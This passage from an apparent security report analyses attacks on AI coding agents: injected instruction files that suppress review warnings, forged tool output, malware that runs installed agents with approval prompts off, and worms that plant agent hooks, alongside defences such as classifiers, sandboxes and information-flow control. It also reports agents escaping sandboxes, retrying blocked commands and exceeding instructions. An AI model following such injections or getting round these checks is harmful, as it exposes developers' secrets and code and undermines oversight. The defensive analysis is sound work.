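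The change to token storage takes one line and prevented no useful reviews, so any project can make it. It does not protect other credentials, such as the model's API key.

The researchers recommend the cheap combination for projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' work. It still allows two attacks. One is the billing attack, in which an attacker submits a very long pull request with instructions to write a very long answer. The researchers estimate that 100 such pull requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111. Restricting the agent's tools doesn't prevent this, because the model still has to read the text.

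The full combination of measures stops all nine attacks by refusing to review strangers' contributions, which defeats the purpose of automated review for many open-source projects. The filter for trusted contributors alone also stops all nine and produces one more useful review. The other measures would matter if an attacker took over a trusted account, but the study did not test that case.

Projects can also require a maintainer to approve each workflow run for an outsider's pull request. The agent then can't start without approval, but it is just as exposed if the maintainer approves the run without noticing the malicious file.

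Removing Markdown files may also become less effective. Gemini CLI already loads custom commands from another type of file, and agent makers keep adding new types. The researchers did not test attacks through those files, but a filter that removes only Markdown would let them through.

### Why a corrupted review is harder to stop than a stolen token

To steal a token, an agent has to find it, run a tool that reads it and send it out. Maintainers may be able to prevent this by removing just the token, the tool or the channel for sending data out. They can also revoke a stolen token once they discover the theft.

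An attacker can corrupt a review without making the agent take any forbidden action. In one of *GitInject*'s attacks, a pull request adds a security module that compares secret tokens but stops at the first wrong character. This subtle flaw could let an outsider work out a token by measuring response times. The pull request also adds a CLAUDE.md file that tells the reviewer not to comment on comparisons in security code because another team handles them.

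Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the flaw when the file was absent, but with the file present it wrote an ordinary review that mentioned only other problems. Restricting its tools, removing its token or preventing it from merging the code would not have restored the missing warning, and a maintainer who relied on the review could still have accepted the flaw.

Removing untrusted instruction files stops this version of the attack. But similar text in the pull request itself also worked against GPT-4o mini and two Gemini models, and this was the other attack that survived the combined defenses. It is harder to remove because an agent reviewing a pull request has to read material the pull request's author wrote.

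An attacker can mislead a reviewing agent without giving it instructions. Choi and colleagues, whose forged GitHub comments deceived agents about who had written them, also forged the output of a tool. A malicious pull request contained text that looked like the result of a step the agent had not performed. The agent took the text as genuine and merged the pull request without reviewing the code. In separate tests, forged records in JSON, a common data format, misled six models in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases.

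A pipeline could require the harness to check its own log to confirm that the agent opened the changed files. This would catch a review that never took place, but not one where the agent read the code and reached the wrong conclusion.

For simpler jobs, maintainers can limit the effect of a wrong answer. Hamsen and colleagues describe a workflow in which Claude reads a pull request's title from one file and writes a category to another. Ordinary code then checks that the answer is one of three permitted words and applies the label, using a token that Claude never receives. A successful injection could do little more than get the pull request mislabeled. A code review can't be limited to a few permitted answers, because its purpose is to report problems the maintainers did not anticipate.

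## Malware that uses coding agents already installed

Malware already running on a developer's machine can have a coding agent search for secrets. It can also copy the credentials and logs the agent keeps, or change the agent's settings so that the harness runs the malware again later. These attacks don't require the attacker to trick the agent into starting the malware.

Approval prompts do little to stop malware from using an installed coding agent, because the program that starts an agent also sets its options. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q (Amazon's coding assistant) can run without asking the user for approval, and malware can start them that way.

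### The Nx compromise

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with about 6 million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions on npm that used the victims' own agents to look for secrets. Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, gives the project's account of the break-in, and Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, analyses the malware. The attack went as follows:

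1. The attacker opened a pull request with shell commands in its title. An Nx workflow that checked titles ran the commands, using a token that could change the repository.
2. The commands started Nx's publishing workflow on a branch with an altered script, which sent the npm publishing token to the attacker.
3. The attacker used the token to publish eight malicious versions of the main package, along with versions of several related ones.
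4. When someone installed one of these versions, a script collected environment variables and the user's GitHub and npm tokens. It also started any of the three agents it could find, with a prompt to list files that might hold secrets.
5. The script created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the results there.

The upload let the attacker collect the data without running a server that investigators could trace. It also let anyone else read the data until GitHub took the repositories offline.

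Some victims had not installed Nx themselves. The Nx extension for Visual Studio Code checked the version number by downloading and running the latest release, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware.

Strumpflohner says the exposure lasted four hours, and Kurmi says it lasted five hours and 20 minutes. In Kurmi's timeline, which explains the difference, npm removed the malicious versions of the main package after about four hours, and Nx revoked the compromised account's access 68 minutes later.

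### What the agents found

According to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. Wiz collected data from more than 1,000 of the original leaks and checked how much the agents had contributed.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Victims with at least one of the three agents installed | About 50% |
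| Claude runs in which the model refused | Almost 25% |
| Gemini runs that failed because the agent could only read the project folder | Almost 25% |
| Cases in which the agent's search led to stolen files | Under 25% |
| Unique valid secrets in the 20,000 stolen files | Fewer than 100 |

Many of the searches covered only Nx's own folder and produced the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Others failed, for example because the account had no credit or the user had not yet approved running the agent without permission prompts.

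The attack leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets. Even allowing for victims outside Wiz's sample, ordinary code must have collected the great majority of them, so the attack would have been nearly as damaging if no victim had had an agent installed.

The attacker tried three prompts in just over two hours. One described the agent as an authorised penetration tester, a security professional who attacks systems with the owner's permission. The description was supposed to make the search sound legitimate, but Wiz found that it led to refusals, and the attacker left it out of the last prompt.

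Claude refused in about a quarter of runs, after the malware had switched off the harness's approval prompts. The model was therefore a separate check, but a weak one. These results are for models from August 2025.

Kurmi calls the Nx attack the first known case of attackers turning developers' AI assistants into tools for a supply chain attack. In a failed attempt a month earlier, someone inserted a prompt into Amazon Q's editor extension that told the agent to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources. The attacker got the command for starting the agent wrong, and Amazon said the prompt did not run successfully in any customer's environment.

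### Why malware would use an agent to search files

Malware has long been able to search a disk for passwords. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that these attackers would have done better to write the code in advance. They could have tested it, it would have worked the same way on each machine, and no model could have refused to carry out the search. They would also have avoided sending requests to AI companies, which can log them and cut off the accounts involved.

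The argument is convincing for Nx, where the attackers asked for little more than a list of file paths in all three prompts, and an ordinary program can match file names just as well. An agent might be more useful if it read the files and worked out, for example, which of 20 passwords opened a company's live database. PromptLock, ransomware from an academic project, used a model in roughly this way to decide what to do with a victim's files and write a personal ransom note. The Nx attackers didn't try anything similar, so their poor results don't show that flexible search is useless.

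Agents could also help malware avoid detection. Many security products look for signatures, which are patterns known from earlier malware. Instructions written in English may not match any signature, and the commands an agent writes can differ between runs. Analysts who run suspicious software on an isolated test computer may also see nothing unusual unless that computer has a working agent.

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* treats the technique as a form of living off the land, an older practice in which attackers use trusted programs already on the machine. Security software may be less likely to flag Claude Code reading hundreds of files than an unknown program doing the same.

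It is unclear whether any of this helped the Nx attackers. The rest of the malware was conventional code that a scanner could still recognise. When Kurmi installed one of the malicious versions under his company's monitoring tool, the tool flagged the package's connections to GitHub, which a normal package has no reason to make during installation. Wiz suspects the attackers used AI mainly for its novelty.

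### The Trivy extension

The attack on the Trivy security scanner's editor extension relied much more heavily on agents. The attacker had stolen publishing credentials through Trivy's build pipeline during the hackerbot-claw campaign and used them to put two malicious versions of the extension on Open VSX.

Cohen, whose account of the campaign dates the pipeline break-in to 28 February 2026, describes what the extension did. Whenever a developer opened a project, it tried to start Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI and Kiro in the background, with their approval prompts off and their output hidden. The two versions gave the agents different prompts:

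| | Version 1.8.12 | Version 1.8.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretext | A forensic investigation with a legal duty to report | A report on the machine's tools and access |
| Data sought | SSH keys, cloud credentials, tokens and financial data | Installed tools, tool servers, login sessions and tokens |
| Where to send it | Every channel the agent could find, including email and Slack | A new repository in the victim's GitHub account |

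Neither prompt was well designed for theft. According to an analysis by the security firm Socket, cited by The Hacker News (2026), the first version spread the data across channels the attacker might be unable to read. The second specified a clear destination, but its instructions were vague enough that an agent might create a private repository, which the attacker could not see.

The attack also worked only if the developer had one of the five agents installed, the agent accepted the options that turned off its prompts, and the agent could reach something worth stealing. For version 1.8.13, GitHub's command-line tool had to be installed and logged in as well.

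Nobody has published the number of machines affected. Robert (2026), in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, says the exposure lasted about 34 hours and notes that no installation figures are available. He also reproduces a timeline from the maintainers' logs in which the attacker was already using a stolen token on 27 February, the day version 1.8.12 appeared, so Cohen's date for the break-in is a day too late.

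Researchers looked for public repositories with the name given in the second prompt and found none. Perhaps nobody installed that version while an agent was available, or perhaps the agents refused, failed or made the repositories private. Cohen overgeneralizes in arguing that agents in permissive modes carry out such tasks without judging whether the claimed authority is real, since some agents refused in the Nx attack.

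### Agent settings and credentials as loot

Malware can steal valuable data from an agent without ever starting it. The agent's API key lets the thief use a paid model at the victim's expense. Its settings may list tool servers and contain the tokens that connect them to databases, issue trackers and cloud accounts. Claude Code's plaintext session files are another obvious target. In the Nx attack, most of the valid secrets in the stolen files were for cloud platforms and AI services, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

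By April 2026, some attackers were targeting agent files. On 22 April, malicious code appeared in tools from the security company Checkmarx and in the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden. Sophos found that the Checkmarx malware collected configuration files for Claude and other AI tools, along with the usual cloud keys and tokens, and that the Bitwarden malware was similar. *Bitwarden CLI 2026.4.0 Compromised on npm* (NewMaxx, 2026) cites Socket's finding that the Bitwarden package also searched for Claude-related files. The Bitwarden malware ran during installation.

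Bitwarden (2026) states that the package was available on npm from 5:57 to 7:30 p.m. Eastern time and that an investigation found no evidence of access to users' password vaults. The malware did, however, take secrets from the machines of developers who installed the package.

Estimates of its reach are rough and don't show how many people lost credentials. Sophos says the package gets more than 70,000 downloads a week, or about 650 in 93 minutes on average. Palo Alto Networks' *Bitwarden CLI Impersonation Attack Steals Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports thousands of downloads.

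Bitwarden's statement makes clear that the package was distributed under the genuine package name, so checking the spelling of the name would not have helped. Palo Alto Networks describes the package as an imitation of Bitwarden's, but Sophos traces it to a compromised component in Bitwarden's build pipeline.

The Bitwarden package was also a worm, which is malware that copies itself to new victims. If it found credentials for publishing npm packages, it added a backdoor to every package that the victim could publish. Palo Alto Networks attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. Raj (2026), in *The Bitwarden CLI Supply Chain Attack*, goes further than the other analyses and says the attackers enlisted coding agents to spread the worm and collect secrets. The evidence is clearer for taking an agent's files, which is also much simpler than enlisting the agent.

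### How Miasma used agent settings to run again

The Miasma worm uses agents in a more dependable way. According to Tenable, Miasma and a related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, search a developer's home folder for agent settings files and add a hook that runs a command at the start of each session. Developers use such hooks for ordinary jobs like preparing a project's tools, so a hook is not suspicious in itself.

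The command starts a copy of the worm stored elsewhere on the machine. Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* explains why the worm is hard to remove. Reinstalling Claude Code leaves the settings file in place, so the worm runs again in the next session. The worm also encrypts each copy of itself differently, so a scanner that compares files with known malware finds no match. A scanner can still look for the hook or for the hidden folder where the worm saves its copy.

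Miasma spread through repositories as well as packages. Forkast reports that on 19 May 2026, attackers used a compromised account to publish a malicious version of Microsoft's durabletask package on PyPI. On 5 June, they used the same account to change the source repository directly. The planted files could run when a developer opened the project, so Miasma no longer depended on anyone installing a package.

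SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* examines one of these changes, in the mantine-datatable project. The commit message described a routine dependency update, but the commit changed no dependencies. It added a 4.3-megabyte program and five ways to start it: through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and the project's test command. SafeDep found the same pattern in more than 120 repositories.

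Visual Studio Code and the test command can start the program without an AI agent, so developers who avoid agents were also at risk. Agents gave the worm more opportunities to run on the machines of developers who use them. If the planted file was a hook, it ran without giving the model a chance to refuse.

*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in an automated sweep that took 105 seconds. Fogel (2026) says the campaign reached 73 Microsoft repositories, but GitHub may have disabled some as a precaution, so fewer than 73 may have contained the worm.

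Fogel's article, published on 10 June, covers a later version called Hades. With one stolen GitHub token, Hades adds agent and editor settings to every repository the victim can change. It can spread to far more places than a worm that spreads only through packages, because nearly all developers can change a repository, while many never publish a package.

Fogel reports that several of the hooks run without a prompt. In Claude Code, a colleague who trusted the project's folder months ago can run the worm just by downloading the latest changes and starting the agent, because the folder stays trusted even when its settings change.

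It is unclear who was behind each version. Some of the malicious commits list Claude as their author, but Fogel warns that the attackers forged this label, so it isn't evidence that Claude wrote the code. Fogel also places Hades in the same family as Miasma and the older Shai-Hulud worms, but attackers can copy one another's code, so this connection doesn't prove that TeamPCP carried out the June attacks.

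Hades also contains a wiper, a program that destroys files, which can start when the victim revokes the stolen token. Revoking a stolen token is normally one of the first things a victim should do, but here the victim has to stop the malware on the machine before doing so.

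## Limits on what an agent may do

A stranger's text harms a developer only if the model follows it, the harness allows the resulting action, and the action reaches something valuable. Developers and toolmakers can set a limit at each of these points, but each limit can be bypassed by different attacks.

### How well models resist injections

AI companies train their models to ignore instructions in the material an agent reads. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to write injections for this training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own test, up from 96.23%. Written security rules are a much weaker defence than training, since in CIPR they affected warnings more than attacks.

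Gray Swan, a firm that attacks AI systems to measure their security, runs a harder test with 1,810 attacks from a public contest. The attacks cover coding, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives rates of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, also after 15 attempts. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks, so the rates for Opus 5 and Astra may not be directly comparable.

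The attacks in Astra's test date from April 2026 or earlier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest in June, July and August.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an earlier round, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models over three weeks. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final message. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was lower in coding scenarios (2.51%) than in computer use (3.13%) or other tool use (4.82%).

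These are 2025 models, and most ran with reasoning turned off. The contest was also easier for attackers than a real attack would be, because they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

### Why a small failure rate still matters

Small risks add up over an attacker's repeated attempts just as they do over a developer's many tasks. Astra's 99.79% leaves a failure rate of 0.21%, which grows as follows if the attempts are independent:

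| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% |
| 15 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 88% |

Real attempts are not independent, and Astra's 8.5% on the Gray Swan test doesn't show how much more often an attacker would succeed with more attempts. If all the scenarios are equally hard, each attempt succeeds about 0.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. If one scenario in 12 is easy and the rest are impossible, 100 attempts would do no better than 15 attempts.

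The contest results suggest the first possibility, at least for older models. Successful attacks on every model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers were not running out of ideas. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts but failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Attackers can also automate repeated attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the contest, compared with 13% for people. Attacks developed against one model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and replayed them on the other models, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

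Some agents help attackers improve their injections. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes a GitHub assistant that posted detailed public comments after failed injections. An attacker could test an injection in a personal repository and use those comments to refine its wording before trying it on a more valuable project.

A low failure rate protects a developer whose agent occasionally reads a prompt injection much better than it protects a project whose pipeline runs whenever a stranger opens an issue.

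### Approval prompts and habit

The harness can ask the user before it runs a command, but this works only if the user reads the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which gives reason to doubt that they read them. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention when the question is about the work itself.

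Anthropic also tested people directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. (Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.) The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap:

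| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone.

Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product, and the testers had none of their own work at stake. Developers might be more careful on their own machines, but that doesn't explain why the testers got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

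Even an attentive user can't judge text they can't see. The GitHub assistant started work when a maintainer tagged an issue, and its developers treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant then did. The penetration testers hid their instructions in an empty link, which the assistant could read but the maintainer could not see.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission checks, so for the users who run them, the alternative to auto mode is no check.

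### How auto mode decides

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's settings cannot switch on the mode that skips checks. If they specify that mode, the session starts with manual prompts.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. A probe scans the material the agent reads. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to the model's context.
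2. The harness allows file reads and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier.
3. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. A malicious web page therefore can't address the classifier directly.
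4. If the quick check objects, the classifier reasons about the action before making a final decision.
5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns to asking the user.

In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

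Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. But with permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so the models themselves stopped nearly all of them and the test provides little evidence about the classifier. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes a reviewer's effect easier to measure.

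The classifier checks the user's messages for consent, so they strongly influence what it allows. *Ajar* (2026) reports that, in its tests, auto mode allowed every call when the instruction for it was in the user's own input. The classifier may therefore provide no useful check when a developer pastes a stranger's setup instructions into the prompt.

An agent may also try to get around a refusal. When Codex's Auto-review blocks a command, it tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around such a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did.

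### Commands whose text looks harmless

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild the project. The usual command runs instructions from a file in the project. Those instructions might delete only the build folder in one project but the source code and its history in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the command is identical in both cases, so a classifier that reads only the command can't tell them apart.

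Their alternative, Caper, runs the command first, in a container with no network access. It records which files the command changed, which credentials it read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the container keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 ordinary development requests that can lead to harm, such as a leaked credential. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks has a matching version in which the tool is harmless.

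| Check | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| CARE, a rule-based checker | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode test ran the agent on GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, so its result does not describe Anthropic's usual product. Caper used the same two models, so comparing it with auto mode is fair. Judging commands more strictly would not have solved the problem either, because without Caper's record of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

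This weakness helps explain the Friendly Fire attack, in which auto mode let Claude run a disguised program that a README described as a security check.

Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as without the record. Caper's main drawback is that the whole task has to run in a container that Caper can restore. An attacker could also write a program that detects the trial run and does nothing harmful until later, and neither set of tasks includes such an attacker.

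### Permitted programs that start other programs

Many harnesses let developers list commands the agent may run without asking. The GitHub assistant in IBM researchers' 2025 penetration tests had a fairly careful list. Its developers permitted the commands it had often used in benchmark tests and left out obviously dangerous ones, such as the command for deleting files. They also banned risky options of the permitted commands and prevented the agent from redirecting output into files.

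The testers still got the agent to run arbitrary programs. Two permitted tools, one for searching files and one for editing text, have little-known features that start other programs. The developers had banned one such feature of the search tool but missed another that does nearly the same thing. The filter also checked commands against fixed text patterns, and a command that matched the permitted list skipped the check against the forbidden list. An attacker could get a forbidden command past the filter by attaching it to a permitted one.

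This is hard to fix by extending the list, because many common developer tools mainly run other code. A rule that allows a test runner also allows whatever is in the tests, and one that allows the Python interpreter allows any Python program. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands, and that many of these rules covered whole interpreters. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside so that the commands go to the classifier, though Anthropic concedes that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

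Narrow lists are still useful when the job is narrow. An agent that only labels issues does not need a terminal, and *GitInject* found that restricting a reviewer's tools stopped some attacks with little downside. In a small experiment by Goel, GPT-5.1 used the terminal in four of ten runs of a task that needed only file tools, so it could have done the task without the terminal.

However, detailed lists become hard to manage. OpenClaw has separate rules for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with a complicated order of precedence. The IBM researchers warn that users may misconfigure these rules or loosen them to get work done, and an audit may not reveal that a valid rule differs from what the user meant.

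### Sandboxes and network limits

The operating system or a container enforces a sandbox's limits, so they apply whatever the command looks like and even if an attacker has deceived the model. A full sandbox has three boundaries:

| Boundary | What it can stop | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading SSH keys or changing files outside the project | Stealing secrets kept in the project, or damaging the project itself |
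| Processes | Controlling other programs or gaining administrator rights | Running any program that is available inside the sandbox |
| Network | Connecting to an attacker's server | Sending data through a permitted service |

Current agents differ in which limits they turn on by default. According to Wu and colleagues, Codex's sandbox blocks network access by default, while Claude Code's sandbox allows access only to approved domains. Anthropic presents the Claude Code sandbox as an option for users who want fewer permission prompts, so users who don't set it up rely on the permission system alone. In Codex's default sandbox, Auto-review examines only requests to go beyond the workspace, so an agent can delete source files inside the project without review.

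Both penetration tests show the consequences of weak boundaries. The GitHub assistant ran in a container that allowed outgoing connections, and the testers used one to open a reverse shell. From there, they could reach cloud storage with copies of other customers' repositories. The second target, a platform for building chatbots, had similar gaps. Its model wrote and ran code for a reverse shell even after identifying it as potentially unsafe.

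Attackers can extract data through an approved domain, even one run by the AI company. VentureBeat describes an attack by PromptArmor on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The sandbox permitted connections to Anthropic's API, and a prompt injection got Claude to send private data through it. The attack worked on Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5. To stop it, a network allowlist would have to distinguish between accounts as well as addresses.

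An agent can also access credentials inside its sandbox. In another part of Goel's experiment, GPT-5.1 accessed secrets in environment variables in all ten runs. Developers can often prevent this by removing credentials from the environment before the agent starts, which is simpler than trying to stop the agent from using them.

An agent sometimes tries to escape its sandbox with no attacker involved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside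 tests harder to predict. In any case, the agent should not be able to change the sandbox's settings, because in the attack on Cursor's browser the agent turned the sandbox off.

A sandboxed coding agent still needs access to package registries, test databases and documentation, and each requires a new exception to the sandbox's restrictions. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance for this reason. Every exception also gives an attacker another possible route.

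### The code that leaves the sandbox

A developer normally wants to use the agent's code outside the sandbox. If the agent has put a harmful line in the date formatter's test setup, the sandbox contains it only until the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal or the pipeline builds the project. Limiting the agent's file access to the project does not prevent this. In tests by Liu and colleagues, agents usually planted such code when a rule file told them to.

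Hooks and editor settings can take effect before anyone deliberately runs the project. A coding agent's sandbox therefore needs to protect settings files, hooks and instruction files inside the project as well as private files outside it.

Caper has the same gap because it examines shell commands but leaves file edits to the harness. It can detect planted code only when a later command runs it. Developers can reduce the risk by running the code the agent writes in a second sandbox that has no credentials, and by reading the changes before merging them. Both steps can miss a subtle flaw, because it may do nothing unusual until the software has users.

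### Labels that follow untrusted data

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts what a program may do with it. Suppose the developer at the bank asks an agent to read a bug report and send a summary to a colleague. The system works as follows:

1. It labels the developer's request as trusted, the bug report as untrusted and the bank's cloud keys as secret.
2. The bug report contains an instruction to send the keys to an outside address. The model is deceived, reads the keys and requests the message.
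3. Before sending anything, ordinary code checks the labels. The address came from an untrusted source, and the message contains secret data.
4. The policy forbids untrusted text from choosing a recipient and forbids secret data from leaving the bank. The code refuses the request, no matter how convincing the injection was.

Labels have to spread to be useful. Once the model has read the bug report, the system must treat everything the model writes as potentially influenced by the report. A simple version of this rule would soon block most useful actions, including the summary. The same problem arises when an agent's privileges drop to those of the last stranger whose text it read.

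*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a system that reduces the risk of prompt injection by splitting the work between two models. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. If the user asks for a summary of a bug report, malicious text in the report can influence the summary but can't add a step that reads secret keys. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

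Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft take a related approach in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Their system, Fides, stores untrusted results in variables that the main model can pass to a tool without reading. If the main model needs information about the contents, a separate model can give a restricted answer, such as yes or no. How much usefulness the agent loses depends on the task. Forwarding a document is easy because the steps are known in advance, but a request to do whatever the document says requires letting the document influence the agent's actions, which the policy forbids.

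Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, whose tasks involve office work, messaging, banking and travel, not coding. CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points would probably be larger for coding. An agent that fixes a bug may have to read a stranger's error report to decide which file to open next, and a package's documentation to decide which command to run, so it can't plan all of these steps in advance.

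A more practical arrangement for coding would let untrusted text influence anything inside a sandbox and apply the labels when work leaves the sandbox. The agent could edit and test freely, but if untrusted material had affected the result, it would need a person's approval to publish a package, use a credential or change the main branch. Untrusted material affects most coding tasks, so the person would still have a lot to review, but they would get far fewer prompts than if they had to approve every command.

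The labels would also have to stay attached when an agent writes data to a file. In OpenAI's two-agent workflow, the agent that read untrusted issues could write an AGENTS.md file that the privileged agent later loaded as guidance. If that file had carried an untrusted label, the harness could have refused to load it.

Labels record where information came from, not whether it is correct. They could stop a corrupted review from triggering an automatic merge, but the review would still be missing the warning.

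## Running development environments as sensitive infrastructure

Companies often give their system administrators a separate computer for administrative work, with no email and little web access, because anyone who controlled it could control the company's network. They also tend to keep the keys used to sign software or payments on a few closely guarded systems. They seldom protect developers' laptops this carefully, even when those laptops give access to the same systems.

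Running a development environment as sensitive infrastructure means protecting the machines, accounts and pipelines where agents work according to what an intruder could reach from them, directly or in several steps. The maintainer of the date formatter may keep no npm token on the laptop, but if the laptop can change the release workflow, an intruder can still use it to publish a malicious version that reaches the bank's customers. The laptop therefore needs about as much protection as the publishing credential.

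### How attackers reached Binance's wallets

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, by working their way through its engineers' computers. Binance published its first findings on 3 November. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. In June, an operations engineer on the wallet team went looking for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues.
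2. In September, someone posing as a project director approached a different engineer on a job site. After two interviews, the job-seeking engineer downloaded a code repository onto a company computer as an "assignment". It installed malware that Binance's security software missed.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more computers. One belonged to the operations engineer and held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on the company's servers. The other belonged to a wallet developer.
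4. On 29 October, the attackers logged in to the wallet developer's computer with the operations engineer's credentials. They deployed a container and ran a script that led to the service that signs Binance's transactions. Through that service, they gave a program of their own partial control over a wallet.

The attackers took 233.46 million XRP in four minutes before moving on to other currencies, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

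The attackers did not need to steal the wallets' keys. In The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi explains that a secure key is little help once attackers control software with permission to sign. The job-seeking engineer's laptop was therefore two steps from the wallets' signing service. In ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*, Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security calls it "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to so large a transaction.

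### The unexplained AI tool

Binance did not identify the internal AI tool in its report or explain how the attackers used it to take over the laptops, as HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* points out. The tool may not have been a coding agent. The attackers may have tricked a model, used credentials stored in the tool, or used a function that let employees manage other computers. ITPro attributes the takeover to a flaw in the tool, but the passages it quotes from Binance mention only "compromised internal AI tooling". According to The National, Binance's repairs covered its internal AI tools as well as the wallet system, so the company evidently considers the tools part of the problem.

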